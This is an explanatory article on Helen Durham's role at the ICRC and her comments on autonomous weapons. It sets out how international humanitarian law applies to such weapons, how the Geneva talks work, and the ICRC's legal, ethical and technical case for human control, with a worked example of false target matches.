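# Helen Durham of the ICRC on autonomous weapons and international humanitarian law

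## Who is Helen Durham, and which laws apply to autonomous weapons?

Helen Durham is an Australian lawyer who specialises in international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how armies may fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. From 2014 to 2022 she ran the law and policy department of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva-based organisation that assists war victims and promotes IHL. States began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014. Once someone has activated these weapons, they select and strike targets without further human intervention. The ICRC at first asked states to set limits on them, and in 2021 it called for new binding rules. Durham's department did much of the legal work behind that change, but little of what the ICRC published on the subject carries her name.

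### Durham's career

Durham earned her doctorate in IHL and international criminal law at the University of Melbourne. She joined the Australian Red Cross in 1996 as its national manager for the laws of war. She told LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, that the job included military exercises with the Australian Defence Force and teaching journalists the basics of the subject. From 2002 to 2006 she worked for the ICRC in Suva, helping Pacific governments understand the laws of war. She then spent two years at the Asia Pacific Centre for Military Law before returning to the Australian Red Cross to lead its work on international law.

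The ICRC (2014) announced Helen Durham's appointment as its director of law and policy, a post on its executive team, in June 2014, and she started the day after the announcement. She was the first woman and the first Australian in the post, according to the Victorian Government's *Dr Helen Durham AO*. She left in 2022 because she had reached the usual term limit. The ICRC's *Internal Regulations of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2017) give directors a four-year term, renewable once, and allow a third only as an exception. Nils Melzer, also an IHL specialist, succeeded her that year.

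Durham became chief executive of RedR Australia, which trains specialists and sends them to humanitarian crises, in July 2023, according to the biographical page *Dr Helen Durham AO*. In October 2024, the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent elected her to its Standing Commission, according to the commission's page *Helen Durham*. The commission handles the conference's business between sessions.

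### Who decides what at the ICRC

The ICRC, founded in 1863, is a private association under the Swiss Civil Code, but its status is equivalent to that of an international organisation. The ICRC's *Our mandate and mission* traces its mandate to the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which bind every state, and to the statutes of the wider Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement. The mandate is to give practical help to people caught up in war and to promote the law that protects them.

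Only states can adopt treaties, so the ICRC's role does not include making IHL. But the Movement's statutes do give it the task to "prepare any development" of IHL, which the ICRC (2017) says it does mainly by drafting texts for diplomatic conferences. An ICRC proposal on autonomous weapons therefore has whatever force states choose to give it.

The ICRC's supreme body is the Assembly, a board of 15 to 25 members. Under the ICRC regulations, it adopts the organisation's policies and its general guidelines for developing IHL. The president chairs the Assembly, represents the ICRC and has the main responsibility for its diplomacy. An ICRC list from Durham's early years in Geneva names Peter Maurer as president. Durham served one level below the Assembly, in the Directorate, the executive body that carries out the Assembly's decisions. Directors attend Assembly meetings when the agenda calls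 for it, but only Assembly members vote.

Durham told LSJ that her department had 400 experts, many of them outside Geneva, and that she spent about half her time in the field. She spent much of the rest representing the ICRC and chairing meetings, sometimes with 200 diplomats in the room. An ICRC organisation chart from the end of 2020 puts legal work, humanitarian diplomacy and relations with armed forces and armed groups under the same director.

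The Legal Division's arms unit does the detailed work on weapons. According to the ICRC's 2024 job advertisement *Disarmament Adviser*, the unit leads the development of ICRC positions on weapons and new military technology and represents the organisation in multilateral negotiations. Kathleen Lawand, a Québec lawyer, has headed it. The head of the Legal Division supervises the unit and reports to the department's director, according to the ICRC's 2026 advertisement *Head of the Legal Division*. Both advertisements postdate Durham's tenure, so some details may have differed in her time, but the Legal Division was already part of her department.

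This matters for attribution because a statement by the president, a working paper from the arms unit and a speech by Durham may make the same argument but come from three different people or bodies.

### How an autonomous weapon works

The ICRC's 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after activation. The ICRC calls selecting and attacking targets the critical functions, and autonomy in other functions alone does not make a weapon autonomous under this definition.

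A loitering munition makes a good example. It is a small aircraft with a warhead, able to circle over an area for a while before it dives. Suppose an army has one that can hunt enemy radars by itself:

1. A soldier activates the munition and launches it towards an area where the enemy probably has radars.
2. Its sensors take readings from the surroundings. Other designs measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight or sound; this one picks up radio waves.
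3. Software compares the readings with a target profile, the sensor pattern that stands for the intended kind of target. Here the profile is the signal of a certain type of radar.
4. When the readings fit the profile, the munition strikes. Nobody confirms the target first.

The soldier has chosen a kind of target, an area and a length of time. Which radar the munition hits, and when, depends on what its sensors detect. If something else gives off the same pattern, the munition may hit that instead.

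The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons doesn't require artificial intelligence. It counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, since the victim's weight or proximity sets off the explosion and the soldier who laid the mine may be long gone. This broad definition may seem strange to readers who associate the term with humanoid robots. Many states share it, but not all states have agreed on a definition.

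A remotely piloted drone falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon because an operator picks the target and decides when to fire. This is true even if the drone flies most of the route by itself, because navigation is not a critical function. A missile that locks on to a target someone has already chosen is not autonomous in this sense either. The ICRC also treats software that recommends targets to a human commander as a separate subject.

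The same aircraft could be a remotely piloted weapon on one mission and an autonomous one on the next. Neil Davison, an adviser in the arms unit, explains in RCRC magazine's *What happens when machines can decide who to kill?* that interest is growing in extending autonomous targeting to weapons now under remote control, including small quadcopters, ground robots and boats.

Several types of autonomous weapon have been in service for years. Close-in weapon systems, typically rapid-firing guns on warships, shoot down incoming missiles. Active protection systems do a similar job for armoured vehicles. Some loitering munitions are also autonomous, as are sensor-fused munitions, which detect a vehicle below them and fire at it. The ICRC says armies mostly use such weapons against targets like missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and with an operator who can step in. Mines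 are the main exception. The ICRC also sees the other limits loosening, as weapons become more mobile and offensive and are used against a wider range of targets.

### The rules of war at issue

IHL has no general treaty rule specific to autonomous weapons, but it still applies to them. The ICRC's *New weapons* (2001) starts from the principle that basic rules of IHL limit a warring party's choice of weapons, whatever the technology. States in the Geneva talks reaffirmed in 2019 that IHL covers autonomous weapons. They disagree about how much the existing rules require and whether those rules are enough.

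Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. More than three-quarters of states have joined it. The United States has not, but the ICRC regards the core rules on attacks as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

The most basic rule is distinction. Attackers may target combatants and military objectives, but never civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warship generally qualifies by its nature. A hotel may qualify while troops are staying in it. A civilian truck that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front can qualify during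 that use, but becomes a civilian object again afterwards.

Civilians can also lose their protection, but only for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base, who is a lawful target during the theft if the aim is to help the other side but remains protected if the aim is personal gain. The two cases look identical from a distance. Additional Protocol I requires that a person be presumed a civilian in case of doubt.

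Distinction also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which are those that the attacker does not or cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as IHL requires. A weapon is itself unlawful if all its normal uses would be indiscriminate.

Nobody may attack combatants who are hors de combat, or "out of the fight", through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture. A soldier's status can change in seconds, and there is no single agreed way to surrender. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France take a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate.

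Proportionality concerns civilians whom the attacker is not targeting. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. An attack on a legitimate military target can therefore be unlawful, though not every attack that kills civilians is. The person responsible must judge this beforehand and must include indirect harm that is reasonably foreseeable, such as a hospital losing power because a strike hit a substation. There is no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. States also differ on how to measure the advantage, and several, including Australia, France and the United Kingdom, insist on considering an attack as a whole and not its separate parts. This matters a good deal for a weapon capable of many strikes.

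Precautions in attack are the practical steps that go with these two rules. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. "Feasible" means practically possible at the time, given both military and humanitarian considerations. Additional Protocol I addresses some of these duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC relies on this wording when it argues for human control.

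Legal review comes before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. If the state later modifies the weapon and alters its function or effects, it has to review the weapon again. Each state conducts its own reviews, and no international body checks the results.

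The last relevant provision is the Martens clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. It says that where no specific rule applies, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Opponents of autonomous weapons often cite it. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself or only guides how other rules are interpreted and developed. The ICRC left both the clause and the ethical concerns out of its 2025 legal analysis.

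### How the CCW makes rules

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the treaty has 128 member states.

The convention is a framework that itself restricts very little. The parties attach protocols to it, each about one type of weapon or hazard. There are five so far, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins must accept at least two of them. The parties hold a regular meeting in most years and a review conference about every five years, and they can set up negotiations on a new protocol at either. An adopted protocol binds only the states that consent to it.

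They take these decisions by consensus, which in the CCW means that a single state can block a proposal. At the review conference of November 2026, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final text, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a report from a newsletter sympathetic to a treaty.

Despite needing consensus, the parties to the CCW banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had fielded them. The ICRC holds this up as a model for autonomous weapons. The parties also restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, but most states thought this too weak for anti-personnel mines and agreed to ban them completely in a separate treaty in 1997. Several military powers have not joined it.

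The CCW parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014, then handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. Every CCW party may attend the GGE, and most speakers are diplomats, accompanied by military and legal advisers. The GGE works by consensus. It can discuss, draft and recommend, but it cannot adopt a protocol, and it can negotiate one only if the parties give it a mandate. The ICRC attends as an observer, so its staff can speak and circulate papers but cannot take part in decisions.

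## What did Durham say about autonomous weapons?

Durham's longest published comment on autonomous weapons is a few paragraphs in a 2019 blog post. Leaving aside the Geneva talks, her other comments are a passing mention at a 2016 conference and a few sentences in a 2025 interview. Many of her speeches about the laws of war don't mention the subject. In 2019 she asked for international limits on autonomous weapons, and in 2025 she said she had pushed for a treaty.

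### From Canberra to Sanremo

In late 2013, while still at the Australian Red Cross, Durham chaired a panel at the Australian National University in Canberra. The event launched an issue of the *International Review of the Red Cross*, whose editorial board she sat on, about new technologies and warfare. According to the ICRC's *Australia* (2013), a short notice of the event, the panellists included Knut Doermann, head of the ICRC's Legal Division, and Ian Henderson, an Australian air force officer who directed a military law centre. They discussed autonomous robots, non-lethal weapons, nanotechnologies and how states review new weapons. The notice doesn't quote Durham, so it is evidence that she was familiar with the subject by then, but not of what she thought about it.

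Durham discussed a related subject the next year, just before her move to Geneva, in an interview for the South Sydney Herald's *Law and peace*. She said that drones, nanotechnology and wars between very unequal sides put pressure on the laws of war. She was troubled by the growing gap between killing and looking into "the whites of people's eyes".

This worry is about distance, which is separate from autonomy. A drone pilot on another continent may still choose every target, while a soldier can activate an autonomous weapon from the next field. The two overlap because in both cases the person responsible may never see the person who dies. Someone who uses an autonomous weapon may not even know who or what the target will be.

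Durham first mentions autonomous weapons by name in her closing remarks at a September 2016 round table in Sanremo, Italy, which the International Institute of Humanitarian Law holds every year with the ICRC. The subject that year was weapons, and the audience was made up of government representatives, academics, military officers and legal advisers. Her remarks fill about two pages of the proceedings, De Vidts and Beruto's *Weapons and the International Rule of Law* (2017).

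Durham's closing remarks mostly summed up what others had said. She said many of the discussions had made it evident that "technology is a good servant but a terrible master", a line adapted from an old proverb about fire. It suits autonomous weapons well, but Durham applied it to the whole meeting, whose programme ranged from chemical weapons to outer space. She also mentioned a tension between the "whacky future" and what seems feasible today.

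Durham was more specific about legal review under Article 36. She spoke of a "low level of compliance" and relayed three reasons speakers had given for states to do better. Commanders want to know that the weapons they use are lawful, the public wants to know the same about weapons under development, and allies want to know that their partners have checked. Legal review is the main safeguard existing law provides before an autonomous weapon reaches the battlefield, so if few states carry out reviews, it is harder to argue that reviews make new rules unnecessary. Durham did not draw that conclusion.

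Durham mentioned autonomous weapons once in the remarks, in a list of hard questions for the future that also included outer space, armed groups and the use of explosive weapons in towns. She proposed more discussion of these questions among the kinds of people in the room, but no rule for any of them.

### The case that weapons treaties work

Over the next two years Durham's speeches were about a more general problem, that many people had stopped believing in IHL. In September 2017 she spoke in Geneva to the states that had joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. In the speech, published as *Address by Dr Helen Durham* (2017), she said people regularly asked her whether IHL was still relevant, and she often answered by citing this convention and the one banning anti-personnel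 mines.

Durham said that states had destroyed millions of the small bombs and cleared hundreds of square kilometres of land. But she acknowledged that the convention had 102 member states against a target of 130 by its next review conference, that there were reports of cluster munitions in several current wars, and that the number of new casualties had risen in 2016. She asked the armed forces that were reluctant to give up the weapons to reconsider, arguing that the weapons' unreliability limited their military value anyway.

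The address contains nothing about autonomy, and the precedent of mines and cluster munitions applies only partly to autonomous weapons. Campaigners against those weapons could point to thousands of people already killed or maimed, while those who wanted limits on autonomous weapons in 2017 were mostly arguing about future harm. The pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers is a closer parallel, but it was a much smaller success because armies had never relied on the weapon they gave up.

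Durham didn't mention autonomous weapons or AI in the first Raoul Wallenberg Address, which she gave in Stockholm in June 2018 and which was published in the Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *The Real Power of Hope* (2018). She argued that violations of the law make news while compliance is invisible, since no newspaper reports that a correctly aimed strike spared a thousand people. She cited an ICRC survey of 17,000 people in which 49% of those living in conflict zones thought IHL made a difference, while only 36% of respondents in Switzerland and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council found it helpful.

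Durham made a similar case to a general audience in a TEDxSydney talk, *The Limits of War*. The ICRC's two-sentence summary is that basic human values can prevail even in the worst conflicts and that even wars must have limits. The summary does not mention weapons.

### Black magic, zombies and dragons

On 17 June 2019, Durham gave the closing keynote at a conference on current issues in armed conflict, organised by the Geneva Academy, a school of humanitarian law and human rights. Noam Lubell, a professor of international law at the University of Essex, responded. The event page, the Geneva Academy's *Black Magic, Zombies and Dragons* (2019), has a video but no transcript. Durham also published a post with the same title on the ICRC's law and policy blog. It was one of the blog's most read posts of 2019.

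The ICRC post *Black Magic* takes its title from three comparisons. The magic comes from Papua New Guinea, where a health minister who was also a tribal chief told Durham that the Red Cross emblem worked like magic, protecting those who believe in it and protect it. Durham thought the same was true of IHL, and that lawyers who talk only about violations help to break the spell. The zombies are people whom governments label terrorists and then treat as less than human, although the law protects them like anyone else once they are hors de combat. The dragons are new weapons.

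Durham had been watching the last episodes of the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*, in which dragon fire destroys a crowded city. She wrote that the dragons observed neither distinction nor the prohibition of unnecessary suffering, which bans weapons that injure combatants more than any military purpose requires. The scene made her think about "the power of new weapons and the degree of human control". She noted that the series is full of killing and torture from the start, but that the burning of the city was the tipping point, when its characters finally saw what such attacks do to civilians.

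From there the post moves to the real world. Durham wrote that states were discussing limits on autonomy in weapons so that humans would keep both control of decisions to use force and responsibility for them. Major powers were investing heavily in AI for military advantage, and an arms race might lead them to deploy it before they had thought through the risks. The ICRC, she wrote, saw at least three areas of concern:

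- autonomous weapons that use AI
- cyber and information warfare
- systems that help people make decisions in war, or make the decisions themselves.

For all three, she called for a human-centred approach, with AI as a tool to "augment – not replace – human judgment". She came closest to a policy demand when she said the ICRC was still asking for "internationally agreed limits", so that people would stay in control of weapons and of decisions to use force. She said nothing further about autonomous weapons, and devoted the second half of the dragons section to cyber operations.

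Durham wrote "I" about the television series and "we" or "the ICRC" about policy, a fair sign that the dragons were her own idea and that the demand for limits was already the ICRC's. Peter Maurer, the ICRC's president, later dated that demand to 2015, in *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*. The blog carries a disclaimer that its posts "may not be interpreted as positioning the ICRC in any way" unless they specifically indicate otherwise. The post is therefore good evidence of how the director of law and policy explained the ICRC's position in 2019, but a formal document would be a better source for the position itself.

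"Internationally agreed limits" could mean a treaty, a political declaration or a shared code of practice. Durham did not ask for a treaty in the post, and an earlier passage suggests that she did not have high hopes for one. She wrote that consensus on new norms was "almost impossible" these days. The states discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva could only decide by consensus.

### Is a dragon an autonomous weapon?

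The dragon comparison illustrates a deliberate attack rather than a loss of control. In the series, a queen named Daenerys rides the dragon and directs it to burn a city street by street after the defenders have surrendered. Because she selects the targets throughout, the dragon is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. In legal terms, she is a commander attacking civilians and soldiers who are hors de combat, and it is clear that she should be put on trial.

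The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, a 2019 paper that Durham listed as further reading, links the loss of human control to unpredictable consequences for civilians. In this scene, however, the consequences were predictable, and Daenerys intended them. Her foot soldiers also join in the killing, so the scene does little to support relying on human judgement. An opponent of new rules could use it to argue that a machine programmed to hold fire after a surrender would have done better.

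A better example comes earlier in the same series, when one of the dragons, flying loose, kills a shepherd's small daughter. Daenerys never ordered it and didn't know until the father brought her the child's bones. She can't find that dragon, so she chains up the other two. This is much closer to the ICRC's concern. Someone releases a weapon, it strikes a victim its owner never chose, and the remedy is to restrict where the weapon can go. The match is still imperfect, because a dragon has a will of its own, while an autonomous weapon only compares sensor readings with a target profile.

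Durham's comparison is defensible on narrower grounds. She wrote about the power of new weapons as well as control over them, and the scene shows how much destruction one person can cause with a weapon that obeys every order. The tipping point also fits history, since outrage at visible suffering helped produce the bans on mines and cluster munitions. But if states waited for such outrage, they would act on autonomous weapons only after a massacre, and the ICRC wanted them to act earlier.

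The line about augmenting human judgement is easier to apply to software that advises a commander, who can still say no, than to an autonomous weapon, where nobody approves the particular target. A strict reading would rule out the guns that warships have used for years to shoot down incoming missiles, and the ICRC has never asked for that. The line could also be read more loosely, to allow the human judgement to come earlier, when someone decides where, when and against what to activate the weapon. Durham did not say how much judgement at that stage would be enough, and states have been arguing about that question.

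### From limits to a treaty

In September 2019 Durham was back in Sanremo for a round table on new technology in warfare. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's programme, *Whither the human in armed conflict?* (2019), lists her as giving a welcome address and closing words. One session used a scenario involving autonomous weapons to examine how much human control existing law requires. Netta Goussac of the ICRC's arms unit chaired it, and the speakers were Richard Moyes of the organisation Article 36 and Michael Meier, a lawyer with the US Army. The programme does not give the text of Durham's remarks, but the institute has since published the proceedings, where readers can check whether she said anything about autonomy.

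Durham wrote little about new technology for the blog. Only two of the twelve posts on the ICRC's page for Durham, which starts in September 2018, have the tag "New Technologies". They are the dragons post and the ICRC's *Cyber operations during armed conflict* (2020), which is about cyber attacks. Women in war, sexual violence and counterterrorism come up more often.

Durham may have discussed autonomous weapons in two later lectures, but only the announcements are available, and neither mentions these weapons. In October 2021, months after the ICRC had called for binding rules, Durham gave the Geneva Academy's opening lecture of the year to incoming students. The announcement, the Geneva Academy's *Respect for International Humanitarian Law in the 21st Century* (2021), lists new technologies in warfare among the themes, along with climate, pandemics and urban fighting. In 2023, after leaving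 the ICRC, Durham gave a public Red Cross Oration. The announcement for that lecture, Inspiring Tasmania's *The Future Battlefield* (2023), mentions advances in AI as one of the changes facing the laws of war.

Durham also recorded a podcast in October 2023 for her new employer, RedR Australia, titled *Dr. Helen Durham is balancing courage and compassion* (2023). She spoke at length about negotiating and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but not about autonomous weapons or AI.

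Durham returned to the subject in Devpolicy Talks' *Solving wicked humanitarian problems*, a podcast interview recorded shortly after Australia's 2025 election. Robin Davies of the Australian National University asked what she was proudest of from Geneva. She named the nuclear treaty first, then her work with the ICRC's president on a call to diplomats for a new treaty on autonomous weapons. She said the ICRC had spent ten years asking states where in the chain of decisions humans had to be involved, and called for a treaty when it didn't get an answer it was happy with. "Now that might take 10 years," she added, but it was a start.

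In those few sentences, Durham gives her plainest account of why the ICRC moved from urging limits to calling for a treaty, which is that it had tried asking first. She was recalling events several years later, in a conversation mainly about other things, and the first "ten years" looks like a round number. By Maurer's dating, the ICRC had been urging limits for about six years when it changed its position.

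In the same interview, Durham conceded that states with nuclear weapons were not going to sign the treaty banning them: "You don't get smokers to develop anti-smoking law". The point was to have a norm and a place to apply pressure. This may explain why she would still have thought a treaty on autonomous weapons worthwhile if it came slowly or without the major military powers. Speaking about landmines, she similarly told LSJ that law can stigmatise a weapon until people take it for granted that nobody uses it. She said that when she was younger, she had naively thought passing a law was enough.

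Durham did not apply either remark to autonomous weapons, and it is hard to shame an army for using one if nobody outside that army can tell that it did. An investigator can identify a landmine or an unexploded cluster bomb by looking at it, but a drone that struck by itself may leave the same wreckage as one with a pilot, since the same aircraft can work both ways.

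## Why does the ICRC insist on human control, and what does it mean in practice?

Durham said the ICRC had spent ten years asking states where in the chain of decisions humans had to take part. Over the same period it worked out its own answer, which it called human control. The term covers the human judgement, and the practical limits on a weapon's design and use, that let the user foresee and restrict the weapon's effects. The ICRC's legal, ethical and technical arguments for human control rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

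### How the ICRC built its position

The ICRC began working on the subject in 2011, according to its *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), well before Durham became director. In March 2014 it held a meeting where states and independent experts discussed the technical, military, legal and humanitarian aspects. A second meeting, in March 2016, focused on the critical functions. In its report on that meeting, the ICRC found no clear technical line between "automated" and "autonomous" weapons, and argued that "all such weapons raise the same core legal and ethical questions". This helps explain why its definition covers simple weapons as well as those with AI.

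In August 2017, 14 outside experts, mostly academics, met ICRC staff in Geneva for two days to discuss the ethics of autonomous weapons. Neil Davison of the arms unit wrote the 2018 report from that discussion. The ICRC's 2019 paper on AI then extended the reasoning to cyber operations and to software that advises commanders. Like Durham's dragons post, it states that AI should augment human decision-makers, not replace them.

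The last step was to describe what control would look like on a battlefield. The ICRC worked on this with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and their work led to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020). The report gives its four authors' own views, not the official position of either institution, although the ICRC has since cited it as a source for its proposals.

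### The legal argument

The legal argument has three premises:

1. The rules on attacks bind people. States and armed groups can only act through human beings, and a machine cannot owe a duty or answer for breaking one.
2. The rules require people to judge a particular situation. Nobody can reduce "excessive" civilian harm or "direct participation in hostilities" to a number and program it in.
3. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where.

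The user therefore has to judge the strikes in advance, and can do so only if there are few enough possibilities to think through. The ICRC developed this argument at length in its October 2025 position paper, which it reissued that December with a summary and minor edits.

When an attack begins is an important legal question. The ICRC says that it begins when the weapon is activated, because after that no human judgement is guaranteed. Some lawyers say that it begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. The ICRC points out that several treaty rules on attacks apply to a mine from the moment soldiers lay it. Boulanin and colleagues add that anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger from activation onwards, even if the sensors have not found it yet.

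On this view, a commander who activates the weapon must make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. The commander must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes, and cannot leave these legal judgments to the weapon's software.

How hard that is depends on the target. An enemy submarine sounds and moves differently from a merchant ship, and it will still be a military objective in an hour. A utility truck is much harder. Soldiers may be using one truck while civilians flee in another of the same shape, and the sensors pick up the shape. The ICRC therefore thinks it difficult, if not impossible, to use autonomous weapons lawfully against objects that are military only because of how someone is using them.

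Proportionality is also hard to judge, because the user has to weigh civilian harm without knowing where the strike will land. According to the ICRC, an army that sends loitering munitions against several radars as part of one assault on an air-defence system may weigh the advantage of each strike in light of the whole assault. If the strikes are unconnected, the army has to justify each one separately.

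The ICRC says that a technical feature such as automatic deactivation does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions. An army also cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying that its weapon was too fast for anyone to step in. If the army could feasibly have used another weapon that allowed a warning or a last-minute cancellation, the law may have required it to do so.

The second premise is the most disputed. At the 2019 workshop behind the SIPRI report, some experts thought that better technology could eventually meet the law's requirements with less and less user control during an attack. Others thought that the law requires human judgement however good the machine is. The treaty text doesn't explicitly settle the question, so the ICRC infers its answer from rules addressed to people, which is a reasonable reading.

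### The ethical argument

The ethical argument applies even to an autonomous weapon that breaks no law. It is based on what the ICRC calls human agency (a decision to kill should express some person's intention), moral responsibility (that person should be able to justify the decision) and human dignity (how someone dies matters as well as whether they die).

A soldier who kills another soldier can give a reason, and others can dispute it. When an autonomous weapon kills a soldier, the only explanation may be that the victim matched a target profile, which identifies the cause of the death but doesn't justify it. A human soldier can also decide not to shoot, out of mercy or because the killing would achieve nothing. A weapon that fires whenever the data match can't make that choice. Christof Heyns, then a UN expert on unlawful killings, said that such a weapon turns people into "zeros and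 ones in the digital scopes of weapons".

Taken strictly, this argument would require a person to think about every use of force. That would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those that shoot down missiles and other targets with nobody inside. In 2018 the ICRC asked only for a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between what the user intends and what the weapon does, and didn't specify how close. It also said that the ethical concerns might rule out autonomous weapons that target people, and in 2021 it recommended ruling them out.

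Dignity is the hardest part of the argument to assess. An artillery shell can kill soldiers the gunner never sees, and few people think artillery should be illegal for that reason. The ICRC distinguishes artillery from autonomous weapons because the gunner chose where and when to strike. That difference is real, but it may not matter much to the person being shelled.

The ICRC also looked at public opinion, because the Martens clause refers to the public conscience. In a 2017 Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries, 56% opposed autonomous weapons and 24% supported them. Opposition ranged from 31% in India to 69% in Russia. The ICRC warned that public opinion is not the same as public conscience, and that respondents may not have had the same weapons in mind.

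### The technical argument

The law and the ethics both depend on users being able to roughly foresee what their weapons will do. The technical argument is that autonomy makes this harder, and that machine learning makes it harder still.

Even a weapon with simple fixed rules is somewhat unpredictable. Its designers may know that it will do y whenever x happens, but the user doesn't know where or when x will happen, or who will be standing nearby.

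Machine learning makes the rules a system follows uncertain, because the system derives them from data. Its developers may not know what it has learned or be able to explain its output. The ICRC cites researchers who tricked an image classifier into labelling a 3D-printed turtle a rifle. In a war, the enemy would look for such tricks. If the system keeps learning after it is tested, the test results no longer apply to the weapon in use.

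The ICRC concludes that if users can't understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do, using it is "tantamount to blind firing". Such a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, so existing law prohibits it. The ICRC thinks this likely applies to weapons that keep learning after activation and to some swarms.

The case is weaker against a system that has stopped learning. An army could train an image recogniser, freeze it and test it thousands of times. Its users might not be able to explain each result, but they would have some idea of how often it is wrong.

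Arguments based on what machines cannot do also go out of date. Boulanin and colleagues illustrated the limits of computer vision with a photograph of Barack Obama playing a prank, which software at the time could not understand. AI models can now explain pictures like that. That doesn't mean a small drone can recognise a surrender through smoke when an enemy is trying to fool it, but the ICRC is safer relying on arguments that don't depend on the state of the technology.

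### What control looks like

The experts at the 2019 workshop disagreed about law and technology, but Boulanin and colleagues found that both camps accepted three kinds of practical measure:

- Limits on the weapon, such as which targets it may strike, over how large an area and for how long. The ICRC's 2025 paper adds a limit on the number of strikes. A fail-safe can shut the weapon down or destroy it if it malfunctions or leaves its area.
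- Conditions on the environment. The user activates the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeps them out with barriers, warnings or exclusion zones for ships and aircraft.
- Supervision. Someone watches the weapon and has the information, the time and the communication link to veto a strike or switch it off.

The right mix depends on the circumstances. A user who expects an enemy to jam the communication link, for example, has to set tighter limits on the weapon beforehand, because jamming would end supervision.

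Supervision is perhaps the most reassuring of these measures, but people are bad at it. They trust a reliable machine too much and an unreliable one too little, and their attention drifts. American Patriot air-defence systems hit friendly forces in two incidents in Iraq in 2003. The commander in charge asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

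It also takes a lot of people. The SIPRI report cites a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the safe number of humans:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

One drone with one payload needs three people, and ten such drones need 21. Armies will be tempted to use fewer people, because they want autonomy partly so that one soldier can do the work of several.

Having a human approve each target doesn't guarantee control either. Boulanin and colleagues regard a weapon as effectively autonomous if its operator rubber-stamps whatever it proposes.

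### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A loitering munition is looking for a certain type of armoured vehicle over 100 square kilometres. Each square kilometre contains 20 other objects that its sensors will examine, such as tractors, vans and sheds. For each of them there is a 0.5% chance that the software wrongly matches it to the target profile. The expected number of false matches is:

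100 × 20 × 0.005 = 10

A weapon that correctly identifies 99.5% of harmless objects would still produce ten false matches if it examined 2,000 of them. The table shows what happens when the user changes the limits.

| Search | Non-target objects | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 100 square km | 2,000 | 10 |
| 5 square km | 100 | 0.5 |
| 5 square km, for five hours, with 20 new objects arriving each hour | 200 | 1 |
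| 5 square km in an emptier place, with 2 objects per square km | 10 | 0.05 |

The smaller area helps a lot, but 0.5 expected false matches still means about a 39% chance of at least one, if the errors are independent. Searching for longer undoes part of the gain, while searching where there are fewer civilian objects cuts the risk much further. The number of strikes also matters, because a munition with one warhead can hit at most one wrong object, while a swarm could hit all ten.

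Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the local farmers all drive a tractor that resembles the target, the weapon may mistake every one of those tractors for it. An army also can't be sure that the 0.5% it measured on a test range will hold in enemy territory. And the arithmetic doesn't show how much risk is acceptable, which a person still has to judge.

### The wounded soldier

These limits are better at preventing a weapon from striking the wrong kind of target than at preventing it from striking the right kind at the wrong time.

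Suppose a weapon targets people carrying rifles, and its user activates it for ten minutes over a small area that contains only enemy soldiers. A bullet then hits one of them in the stomach, and the soldier lies on the ground still holding the rifle. The sensors correctly detect a person with a rifle, but the soldier is now hors de combat, so attacking them is illegal.

A shorter activation would make this less likely but not impossible. The software could spare anyone who lies still, but then it would also spare snipers. It might still kill a wounded soldier who was writhing in pain or crawling towards the enemy for help. The ICRC notes that a soldier putting down a weapon to surrender may look much like one about to shoulder it and fire.

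A supervisor with a clear view and enough time could prevent the strike. But to do this reliably, the supervisor would have to look at each person before the weapon fired, which would make it close to a remotely controlled weapon.

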